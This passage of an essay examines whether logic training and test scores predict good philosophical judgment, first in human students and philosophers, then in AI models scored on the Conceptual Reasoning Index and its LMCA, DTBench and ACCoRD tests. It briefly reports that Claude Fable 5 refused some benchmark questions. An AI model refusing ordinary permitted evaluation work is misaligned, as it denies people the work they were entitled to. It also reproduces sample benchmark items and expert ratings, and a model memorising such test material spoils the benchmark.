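Cheng and colleagues also gave some people a brief lesson on obligations, which did help, especially with realistic versions of the task. Lehman and colleagues, who include one of the 1986 researchers, conclude that people reason about everyday life with rules about permission, obligation and cause, and seldom with the rules of formal logic. Among the University of Michigan graduate students they tested, training in law, medicine and psychology improved reasoning about conditionals, while training in chemistry did not. They had expected this of law, which constantly deals with permissions and obligations. However, the students had chosen their own subjects, and with only 31 first-year chemists, the study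 could have missed a modest improvement in that group.

The selection task may also be a bad test of what a logic course teaches. Dan Sperber and colleagues raised success rates above 50% just by changing the problem's content to make the right cards seem more relevant. If the content can lead people to the right cards before they reason, a logic student's failure to improve is weak evidence about whether the student learned any logic.

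Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with a more direct test. Each of the 16 questions gave a rule, such as "if the letter is M then the number is 5", and a further fact, and asked whether a conclusion had to follow. Half of the inferences were valid, and the other half affirmed the consequent or denied the antecedent. The students, at a private American university, were mostly studying computing, engineering, physics or business. They took the test before and after 37.5 hours of logic lectures, and 57 provided usable results both times.

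The 33 students who had probably already studied some logic improved from 10.2 to 11.6 out of 16. The other 24 improved only from 9.9 to 10.1. Attridge and colleagues suggest that students need a certain amount of exposure to logic before their reasoning starts to improve.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. They guessed who had studied logic from each student's degree programme, so the group that improved were students in computer science, software engineering and electrical engineering, who may have been practising similar reasoning in other courses that semester. There was no control group of students who didn't take the course. If earlier logic teaching had prepared these students to learn more, one might also expect it to have raised their starting scores, but the two groups started almost level.

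After the course, students still answered only about half of the questions on affirming the consequent correctly on average, no better than guessing. The scores varied a lot, so some students had probably learned to reject the inference while others accepted it nearly every time. The questions were also very close to the course material, so a student who improved on them might still miss the same mistake in an argument about free will.

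Some evidence suggests that logic courses have wider benefits. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compares a logic course that used a graphical computer program with a traditional one, and reports significant transfer from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. Which teaching method worked better depended on the student's aptitudes.

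Subjects other than formal logic may also have this effect. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed 44 sixth-formers in England taking mathematics and 38 taking English literature instead. After a year, the mathematics students' reasoning about conditionals had changed more, although nobody had taught them logic. Of 929 questions in the mathematics exams from that period, only one contained an explicit "if…then" sentence.

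The mathematicians had become better at rejecting the two fallacies but worse at accepting *modus tollens*, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Attridge and Inglis explain this by suggesting that the mathematicians had come to read "if p then q" as irrelevant when p is false. Someone who reads it this way can reach the *modus tollens* conclusion only by a roundabout argument. Several earlier studies had found that people with higher intelligence scores accept *modus tollens* less often. The disputes about "if" therefore affect the human evidence too, because a total score on such a test can combine an improvement in reasoning with a change in how someone understands the word.

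### Philosophy majors' test scores

Philosophy majors do very well on the LSAT, a law school admission test made up mostly of logical reasoning, and on the verbal part of the GRE, a general test for graduate school. American philosophy departments have advertised these results for decades. But people who are already good at reasoning may be more likely to choose philosophy.

In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) gave students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one well-known question, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five. The students scored far above the general population before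 the course could have taught them much. After reviewing earlier research, Prinzing and Vazquez concluded that there was no strong evidence either way about whether philosophy makes people better thinkers.

Prinzing and Vazquez changed their minds a year later in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025). They analysed records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test, when they arrived. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any GRE and LSAT scores at the end of college. Those who graduated from 2010 onwards rated their own habits of mind, such as curiosity and openness to other views, on arrival and at the end of college.

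Prinzing and Vazquez used students' starting scores to separate selection from training, at least partly. Wealth, schooling and parents' education all affect test results, but much of their effect comes before college. If philosophy majors did well only because of such advantages, they should later do about as well as other students who started with the same scores.

Selection was substantial. A student whose SAT verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy, while the mathematics score made no significant difference. But the philosophy majors still scored higher after the adjustment, as the table shows. Its third column gives the standardised difference (*d*), the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores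 higher than about 69% of the lower group.

| Measure, adjusted for starting scores | Philosophy majors and others | Standardised difference | Philosophy's rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 573 and 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 and 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | no significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |
| Self-rated habits of mind | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
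| Self-rated openness to other views | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The result for mathematics makes the others more believable, because if philosophy majors were more able or more diligent than their SAT scores suggested, we would expect them to do better at mathematics too. Prinzing and Vazquez also considered whether only the best philosophy students take the GRE and LSAT. Students with high SAT scores were more likely to take the tests, but this tendency was no stronger in philosophy than in other majors.

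The main weakness, which Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, is that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. Students with the same SAT scores could differ in logical ability when they start college, and those who are better at logic might be more attracted to philosophy. Also, if some students left philosophy because they couldn't follow the arguments, the remaining majors would look better even if the teaching had no effect. Giving students the same logic test at the start and end of college would deal with the first problem, and counting everyone who started the major would help with the second.

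The LSAT result for philosophy majors may look better than the results from logic courses because a major involves much more teaching. A semester of logic is perhaps a tenth of a philosophy degree, and the rest involves reading difficult texts, writing essays and defending them. However, the two sets of studies also differ in nearly every other way.

Prinzing and Vazquez mention one study that used a test closer to argument reconstruction. Farieta and Delprato (2024) compared trainee teachers in Colombia who had studied philosophy with similar trainees who hadn't. The philosophy group did better on a test of analysing texts critically, which included reconstructing and evaluating arguments.

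None of this shows that people with high scores do better philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez measured the effect of studying philosophy on test scores, but had no information about the quality of anyone's philosophy. In *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, a short article for general readers, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) add that their measures don't show whether graduates use their abilities to pursue truth or personal gain. They also disclose that the American Philosophical Association, which has publicised philosophy majors' test scores, funded the research.

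### A course in drawing arguments

One study did look at students' philosophical writing. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a 12-week seminar in which first-year students at Princeton diagrammed arguments from contemporary philosophy, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion and David Lewis's paper on whether we are free to break laws of nature. Each diagram had the conclusion at the top and the reasons branching out below it. Brackets showed which premises worked only in combination and which were separate reasons, and dashed borders marked implicit premises. The students practised argument reconstruction for at least ten hours a week and received detailed comments on their work.

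At the start and end of the semester, the students took different versions of a section of the LSAT that tests logical reasoning. The 105 seminar students, in seven courses, got 2.6 more questions right on average at the end, while a control group of 56 other Princeton students gained about 0.5. The effect size (*d*) was 0.71, which Cullen and colleagues say is roughly the difference between the typical student at a top-ten American law school and at one ranked in the top 30.

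The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, but many of the control students had wanted to take it and didn't get a place. The control group started slightly ahead, with 17.4 questions right compared with the seminar group's 15.9, and people with lower first scores tend to improve more when they retake a test. Adjusting for first scores reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still a good result for one course.

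Cullen and colleagues compared the seminar students' essays with essays from a large introductory philosophy course that had the same readings and essay topics for part of one semester. A grader who didn't know which course the students had taken, or what the study was about, marked essays by all 15 seminar students and by 44 students from the introductory course. On nine-point scales, the seminar essays averaged 6.7 for structure, 6.9 for accuracy in presenting the arguments and 7.5 for understanding them, compared with 5.3, 5.5 and 5.8 for the introductory course. The overall *d* was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.48, so the true effect could be small or very large.

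This is better evidence for the productive claim than a rise in test scores, because writing an essay about an argument is part of doing philosophy. But there was one grader and only 15 seminar essays, so we should not put much weight on the exact figure. The researchers had no essays from before the course, so the seminar students may have been better writers already. These students had also applied for a small, demanding class, and by the end four times as many of them planned to major in philosophy as at the start. Some of the improvement could have come from enthusiasm, individual feedback or the number of hours. Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching.

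The three scales are also poor measures of original thought. A student could present Thomson's argument perfectly, in a well-organised essay, and have nothing interesting to say about whether it succeeds. The grader also gave each essay an overall letter grade, and the seminar students averaged half a grade point higher, but the paper doesn't report how much credit went to the students' own objections.

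The study also doesn't show that LSAT scores predict essay quality. It found a difference between groups on each measure, but the two comparisons used different control students. It doesn't report whether the students with the best LSAT scores wrote the best essays, or whether the students whose scores rose most also improved most as writers. The seminar could have improved both skills separately.

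The choice of test can also change how large such an effect appears. Cullen and colleagues describe other argument-visualisation courses whose students took both the LSAT section and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. The effects on the LSAT section were a third as large as those on the California test. They suspect this is partly because the California test's two versions share some identical or nearly identical questions. A large improvement on a test of "critical thinking" may therefore mean much less than it seems to.

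### Why a useful test can look useless

Many graduate departments have asked applicants for GRE scores, so they can compare the reasoning scores of the students they admit with how those students turn out as philosophers. But a professor who notices that the department's best students had no higher scores than its weakest can't conclude that the test is worthless.

The problem is *range restriction*. When everyone in a group has a high score, the differences between scores are small, and other influences explain more of the differences in success. For example, height helps in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are very tall.

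Suppose that, among all applicants, a test would correlate at *r* = 0.5 with the quality of their later philosophical work, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. If a department admits applicants by their test scores, the correlation among those it admits is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *u* is the standard deviation of the admitted students' scores divided by that of all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the department takes the top tenth, *u* is about 0.41, so

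*r*′ = (0.5 × 0.41) / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.17) ≈ 0.23.

The test is as good as before, but its correlation with success has fallen by more than half. In a department with 20 students, the correlation would by chance come out at zero or below about one time in six.

Departments also consider writing samples and letters of recommendation, which can further distort the apparent link between test scores and success. A student admitted despite a mediocre score probably submitted an excellent writing sample. Admitted students with low scores will therefore tend to have other strengths, and high scores could even appear to predict failure.

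The usual solution is to estimate what the correlation would have been without selection. In 2001 Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones did this with studies of more than 80,000 graduate students across many subjects. The corrected correlations between general GRE scores and graduate grades were between 0.3 and 0.4, which gives departments some reason to look at scores. The correlations with how much research the students produced were much weaker. Research is more relevant than grades to original philosophy, but counting publications is a crude way to measure it, and philosophers made up at most a small part of this sample.

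Correcting for range restriction also assumes that an extra point on the test predicts as big a difference in philosophical ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which may be false here. Logic might be like eyesight in driving, which is necessary but doesn't predict who does better among people who already have enough of it. In that case, a low correlation among graduate students is accurate, and correcting it upwards would be a mistake. It is hard to tell whether this is so by studying only people in a selective department, so researchers would need to judge the philosophical work of people with a wide range of scores.

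None of these studies links a checkable skill to the quality of original philosophy. The LSAT results concern philosophy majors as a group, the Princeton essays mostly tested how well students understood other people's arguments, and grades and publication counts are only proxies for quality. A better study would test students separately on logical validity, countermodels and argument reconstruction, and then have several experts rate their original papers without knowing who wrote them. It would also measure general ability, to check whether it explains any correlation.

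### Are philosophers' verdicts steadier?

Judging original papers is slow, and the judges may disagree. It is quicker to check whether philosophers are consistent. For example, a philosopher's view of a moral case shouldn't change with the order in which the cases are presented.

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment of this kind. They gave moral cases to several hundred professional philosophers, to academics in other fields and to people outside universities. One pair of cases involved a trolley heading towards five people. In the first, someone can divert it towards one person, and in the second, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they consider the pushing case first.

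The philosophers showed order effects about as large as those in the other two groups. The same was true of cases about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and of cases about *moral luck* (whether someone deserves more blame when a careless act happens to turn out badly).

A philosopher could defend letting the first case affect the verdict on the second, since seeing the pushing case first might draw attention to a reason against using people that also applies, less obviously, to the diversion. It is harder to defend the effect of order on general principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about these after the cases, including whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Everyone had seen the same cases by then, but the order still made a substantial difference to which principles the philosophers endorsed.

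Their second study, published in 2015, tested whether reflection or specialist knowledge would help. It again included trolley cases, along with a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But if the description says that 400 people will die under the first programme, most people choose the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

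Order and wording affected the philosophers no less than the other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues involved.

These experiments compare groups who saw different versions, so they don't show which individuals would have changed their minds. Some philosophers might have judged every version the same way. The experiments also cover only a few kinds of moral case, which can't represent the whole of philosophy. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists on five well-known biases and found slightly more favourable results. The ethicists still showed some of the biases, but in some cases they did a little better than laypeople.

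Many philosophers think that such experiments test the wrong skill. On this view, a philosopher's expertise is in drawing distinctions, noticing what a theory implies and finding the weak premise in an argument, and using these skills takes weeks or months. A philosopher who publishes on the trolley problem will have compared dozens of cases and answered objections from colleagues and referees. A quick answer to an online questionnaire is a poor sample of that work, and the pause in the 2015 study did not make up for the lack of extended discussion.

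This is a good reply to anyone who takes the experiments to show that philosophers have no expertise. But the method of cases relies on such verdicts. If the verdict that pushing is worse than diverting depends partly on which case came first, the conclusion of a careful argument built on that verdict may depend on the order too. The effect on general principles suggests that this influence can spread quickly. Running the experiment on a view that someone has defended for ten years would be much harder, since nobody can randomly assign philosophers to meet one case before another at the start of their careers.

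Timothy Williamson defends philosophers' verdicts more directly. He points out that philosophy students learn to apply general concepts to particular examples, just as law students learn to analyse hypothetical cases, and argues that critics need good evidence before they dismiss this training. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have supplied such evidence for order effects in moral cases. The comparison with law may still hold for other tasks, such as keeping to what a thought experiment stipulates. Many people who refused Nozick's experience machine ignored its stipulations, a mistake that a philosophy teacher would correct in a first-year essay.

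The two sides agree more than they seem to. If philosophers' expertise doesn't lie in quick verdicts, a poll of philosophers is a weak answer key for a test that asks for such verdicts. To test the expertise philosophers do claim, an examiner would have to ask for arguments and judge those.

The experiments also provide indirect evidence about whether skill at logic makes moral verdicts steadier. Professional philosophers have passed several rounds of selection for reasoning ability, and most have probably studied more logic than the average academic. If skill at logic made verdicts much steadier, the philosophers should have had an advantage on the trolley cases, but they had none. This is unsurprising, since a person can reason flawlessly from either verdict. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman grouped people by training, not by scores on a reasoning test, so the steadiest philosophers in their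 samples could still have been the best logicians.

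## In AI systems, do checkable scores go with good judgment of philosophical arguments?

Nobody has tested whether philosophers who score well on checkable skills are also better judges of arguments, but this is easier to test in AI systems. Researchers can give a model a logic test, have it rate a thousand philosophical arguments, and compare its ratings with those of experts. They can repeat this with dozens of models, including some weaker than anyone admitted to graduate study in philosophy. So far, models that do well on checkable tasks have also tended to judge arguments better. But the strongest models are better at nearly everything, so this doesn't show that logic is a better guide to philosophical judgment than any other hard test.

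### Three tests in one index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index. It combines three tests, called LMCA, DTBench and ACCoRD.

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) measures how well a model judges the quality of objections. The dataset has 560 texts that defend a position, on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them, each rated by at least one expert. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

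The experts give each argument seven scores between 0 and 1. The two most important are *centrality*, which is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and *strength*, which is how far the argument refutes those claims. Multiplying them gives an estimate of how far the argument refutes the whole position. Suppose someone argues that AI systems that remember everything are potentially very dangerous, and a critic describes a harmless system that remembers a lot. This is a good counterexample to the claim that memory always makes a system dangerous, so the objection gets a fairly high score for strength. But the original argument didn't make that claim, so the objection's centrality is close to zero.

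Calculating an objection's centrality sometimes requires arithmetic. If someone holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, then Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X reduces this to 50%, a third lower, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 1/3.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a multiple-choice test about situations where someone has predicted what you will do, or where you are dealing with a copy of yourself. The best known is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take just that box.

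*Evidential decision theory* recommends the choice that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So the theory recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* recommends the choice with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so this theory recommends taking both. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which theory is right, but they agree about what each one recommends here. DTBench has 407 questions with right answers. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Emery Cooper checked every answer.

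ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability that fish feel pain, while another estimates the probability that fish feel pain *and* it is wrong to catch them for sport. Answers of 40% and 55% would be inconsistent, whether or not fish feel pain. Other items test whether the model ranks options consistently. A model wrote nearly 14,000 checks of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers had reviewed and approved.

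Passing the test's probability checks proves very little, because a model that was completely certain of every claim in some absurd but coherent view of the world would pass them all.

The index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and DTBench and ACCoRD 20% each. DTBench and ACCoRD are checkable tasks, while LMCA compares models with expert ratings, which serve as a criterion measure. A single index score combines both kinds of measure, so it can't show whether one predicts the other.

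### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Cooper and colleagues described an earlier, smaller version of LMCA in 2025, with 951 arguments against 442 positions and 1,458 ratings. One of its examples concerns the "is/ought gap", the view that no purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion. Someone claims to have crossed the gap with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
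2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is logically valid, and its defender says both premises are factual. One critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone can accept it while thinking she is wrong about Bertie or that nobody has any moral obligations.

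Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the same objection 0.9. Its response credited the critic with exposing "a well-known fallacy in attempts to bridge the is-ought gap". The response had already identified the premise as a description of a belief, which was the fact needed to reject the objection, but it then treated the word "ought" inside the belief as enough to make the premise moral. Like the fallacy classifiers that flagged good appeals to authority, Opus accepted a familiar-looking criticism without checking whether it applied.

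An elementary logical skill would have been enough here. In a world where nobody has any obligations and Aunt Dahlia wrongly believes that Bertie does, the first premise is true, so it can't by itself commit anyone to a moral claim. A model might be able to construct such a case when a test asks for one and still not think to do so when it reads an objection that sounds right. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. They could prevent some, but not all, of these failures by including examples in the prompt.

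The experts much preferred another objection, which they rated 0.95, 1 and 1. It says that the *second* premise is the moral one, because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. That seems right, but it is less obvious than the ratings suggest. The second premise could be true even in a world without obligations, provided Aunt Dahlia had no beliefs about them. A stubborn defender of the argument could therefore say that neither premise is moral on its own and that the moral conclusion follows only from the two together. Most philosophers would probably side with the raters, since a guarantee that someone is never wrong about morality looks like a moral claim. But an answer key that treats the objection as a complete refutation gives a model no credit for raising this reply.

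### How close are models to the ceiling?

By August 10, 2026, Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best models on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below the estimated ceilings. The highest score on the whole index was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model at the ceiling on all three tests would get about 91:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

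A model can score close to the maximum on a checkable test of decision theory and still have a lot of room to improve at rating arguments. However, we can't directly compare 98% of questions answered correctly with a correlation, and DTBench's questions may be easier.

A test that nearly everyone passes is *saturated*. Range restriction makes a saturated test a poor predictor among the best models, just as it makes GRE scores look useless among graduate students. A score of 98% on DTBench means about eight wrong answers out of 407. If chance decides which difficult questions a model gets wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so DTBench can't reliably rank a model at 99% above one at 97%. A few ambiguous questions could affect the ranking more than any remaining difference in skill.

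The results are also weak evidence that the most capable model overall is not always the best judge of arguments. Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on many outside benchmarks, but Opus 5 beat it on the index. Fable 5 could gain at most two percentage points on DTBench, so that test could account for less than one index point of Opus 5's lead. The rest must come from rating arguments or from consistency. However, Fable 5 refused some of the questions and the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers, so Fable 5's published score partly reflects Opus 5's performance.

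Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will itself begin to saturate around August 2027.

### Logic scores beside argument ratings

Four models appear in both LogicSkills, the introductory logic test by Rabern and colleagues, and the 2025 tests of LMCA, so their scores allow a rough comparison of elementary logic with judgment of arguments.

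Cooper and colleagues used two measures of error in 2025. The *ranking error* is calculated from pairs of arguments against the same position. The error for a pair is zero if the model puts the arguments in the same order as the expert, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Ranking the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia above the good one gives an error of 1, while reversing two objections that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The average error over the dataset was 0.173 for random guessing and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model.

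The *rating error* is a weighted average of the differences between the model's scores and the expert's, with half the weight on the overall rating. Lower is better on both measures.

| Model | Judging logical validity | Countermodels | Ranking error on LMCA | Rating error on LMCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 10% | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 13% | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 42% | 0.111 | 0.301 |
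| o3 | 99% | 99% | 0.094 | 0.236 |

The models that were better at logic were generally better at judging arguments. Neither group of researchers published a correlation, but readers can calculate one from the table. Based on the ranking error, skill at judging arguments has a correlation of 0.99 with skill at judging validity and 0.85 with skill with countermodels. Someone might conclude that philosophers should care more about recognising valid arguments than about refuting invalid ones.

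If we use the rating error instead, the correlation for logical validity falls to 0.73 and the one for countermodels rises to 0.98, which reverses their order. Most of the change comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which placed 12th of 42 models by ranking error but 24th of 29 by rating error. A judge who puts objections in a sensible order but rates nearly all of them too highly would produce this pattern. Cooper and colleagues warn that measures like the rating error partly reflect how good a model expects objections to be in general, which isn't a skill they want to test. The human experts' average overall rating was only a little above 0.3, and on one standard measure of error, most models did worse than a judge who gives every objection that average rating.

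The correlations in LMCA's current scoring avoid this problem, because how generous or harsh a judge is overall doesn't affect a correlation. But the table covers only four models, which is a bigger problem. Two unrelated tests would put four models in the same order about one time in 24, and one unusual model can change a correlation a great deal. The two groups may also have run the models with different settings.

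Comparing two models in the table is more informative than the correlations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged logical validity equally well, but Claude was 29 percentage points better at building countermodels. Their errors in ranking objections differed by 0.007, and each error figure has a margin of error of nearly 0.02. If skill at building countermodels made a large difference to how well a model ranks objections, their ranking errors should have differed more.

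### Taking out general ability

Even a correlation of 0.99 between logic scores and LMCA scores across a hundred models could come from general ability rather than from logic in particular. Chemistry scores would probably also correlate with LMCA scores.

Statisticians try to separate the explanations with a *partial correlation*. For each model, they predict the logic score from its general ability and record how far the real score was above or below the prediction. They do the same for its skill at judging arguments, and then see whether the leftovers correlate. If a model that is unusually good at logic for its level is also unusually good at judging arguments for its level, logic tells us something extra. The formula is

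*r*(LJ·G) = (*r*(LJ) − *r*(LG) × *r*(JG)) / √((1 − *r*(LG)²) × (1 − *r*(JG)²)),

where L is the logic score, J is judgment of arguments, G is general ability, and *r*(LJ) is the ordinary correlation between L and J.

Suppose logic and judgment correlate at 0.90, which looks impressive, and each correlates at 0.95 with general ability. Then

*r*(LJ·G) = (0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = −0.0025 / 0.0975 ≈ −0.03.

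Once we know how capable these imaginary models are in general, we learn almost nothing more about their judgment from their logic scores.

The partial correlation depends heavily on the correlations with general ability. It is about 0.47 if they are 0.90 instead of 0.95, and about −0.69 if they are 0.97. Researchers who know these correlations only approximately could therefore get a clearly positive or clearly negative result. They would also need about 100 models to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a true partial correlation of 0.2 from zero, and models from one company are too alike to count as separate observations.

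Measures of general ability are also imperfect. Suppose logic and philosophical judgment each correlate at 0.95 with true general ability and have no other connection. If 10% of the variation in the measure of general ability is random error, the formula gives a partial correlation of about 0.48, so logic will falsely appear to be linked to philosophical judgment beyond what general ability explains. Controlling for general ability can also understate logic's contribution, because measures of general ability usually include tests of mathematics or reasoning.

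Evidence from real models suggests that general ability explains much of the pattern. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that among models from the same company, newer ones usually judged arguments better than older ones, and larger ones better than smaller ones. The study's ranking of models also broadly matched other rankings. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 and o3 147.1. Their ranking errors on LMCA, where lower is better, were 0.122, 0.115 and 0.094. The three models are therefore in the same order on both measures, though this would happen by chance one time in six.

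There are also exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from October 2024, had a lower ranking error than the newer reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference was small enough to be chance, but the gap in rating error was clearer, at 0.290 compared with 0.321 for o1 and 0.319 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gap may again come from how generously each model rates arguments. Even so, if judging arguments took mostly logical and mathematical skill, o1 should have beaten the older Claude model comfortably.

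A recent dispute about AI safety depends partly on the same point. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, williawa (2026) argues that developers shouldn't try to improve conceptual reasoning in particular. One premise is that AI systems' relative weakness in this skill is "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", meaning almost uncorrelated with them. This premise and the finding that more capable models judge arguments better can both be true, because a *relative* weakness is what remains after allowing for general ability, and it will be uncorrelated with general ability if that allowance is correct. A model's general ability may predict its LMCA score quite well, while a developer who worked on conceptual reasoning could still move the score above or below that prediction.

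The cause of the correlation doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to forecast LMCA scores. If logic scores track general ability and general ability tracks judgment, a logic test is a usable predictor, though no better than other tests of general ability.

### Who decides which objections are good?

All of these comparisons treat the experts' ratings as the standard, so they are only as reliable as those ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the current version of LMCA. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 arguments have more than one. For the rest, which are more than half, the "average expert rating" is one person's opinion.

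Cooper and colleagues checked how far other experts agreed with Cooper's ratings. In the 2025 version, Oesterheld also rated 209 of the arguments. His average rating error against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model of the time. Two other raters, Alexander Kastner and Linh Chi Nguyen, were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though GPT-5 wasn't very far behind her colleagues.

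The researchers also chose 52 arguments at random. Four people rated all of them without seeing each other's ratings, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. After the meetings, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters held opposite views about whether an objection's conclusion was true but largely agreed about how strong the objection was. This is the best evidence in the project that people can rate arguments about unsettled questions without first settling the questions.

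Three large disagreements remained. One was over an objection to the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removes at birth. Both live with the same limits all their lives, so the critic finds it odd to say that one is free to walk around and the other isn't. Four experts rated this objection at 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They understood it equally well but differed about how intuitive the critic's verdict was, as philosophers do about many thought experiments. A model that gave 0.35 and one that gave 0.78 could both be judging well, but the scoring will give a better score to whichever is closer to the average.

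The raters know each other and mostly work together, so they may share habits that other philosophers don't. Some of the rubric's rules are also conventions. If a position has two equally plausible readings, and an objection refutes only one of them, the raters give the objection a very low score. A philosophy teacher might give the same objection a good mark for exposing the ambiguity. The prompt for the 2025 ranking test didn't include this rule, so some of what counted as bad judgment may have been ignorance of the rubric.

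Ratings can also be predictable for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In the 2025 dataset, the long objections that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, and model-written ones were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well by learning to recognise these styles. They also had Cooper recheck the ratings on which the strongest models disagreed with her most. This is a sensible way to find careless mistakes, but it misses any that the models share with her.

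This doesn't mean the ratings are arbitrary. Noise in the ratings lowers every model's LMCA score, but it would change the models' order only if it affected some models more than others. The order could also change if raters from another philosophical tradition weighed objections differently.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used a different set of human judgments. They asked 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, which of two arguments was better in logic, in rhetoric and in how well it served the discussion. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength *s* and assumes that argument A beats argument B with probability

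*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The best judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with people moderately well (κ = 0.49), and its argument scores correlated with theirs at 0.33 to 0.48. Some of the other models agreed with people about as well but agreed only weakly with Llama. They must have been right about different arguments, so two models that agree with people equally well may be good at judging quite different arguments.

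Human standards can also change over time. In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Weinberg (2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the scholars became more familiar with generative AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have noticed that AI had gained formal skill without gaining other philosophical abilities, or they may have raised their standards as AI came closer to meeting them. It is hard to tell which from a study of 16 people. If their standards did change, ratings from different years aren't comparable, which is a reason to give old and new models the same arguments and compare both with the same ratings, as LMCA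 does.

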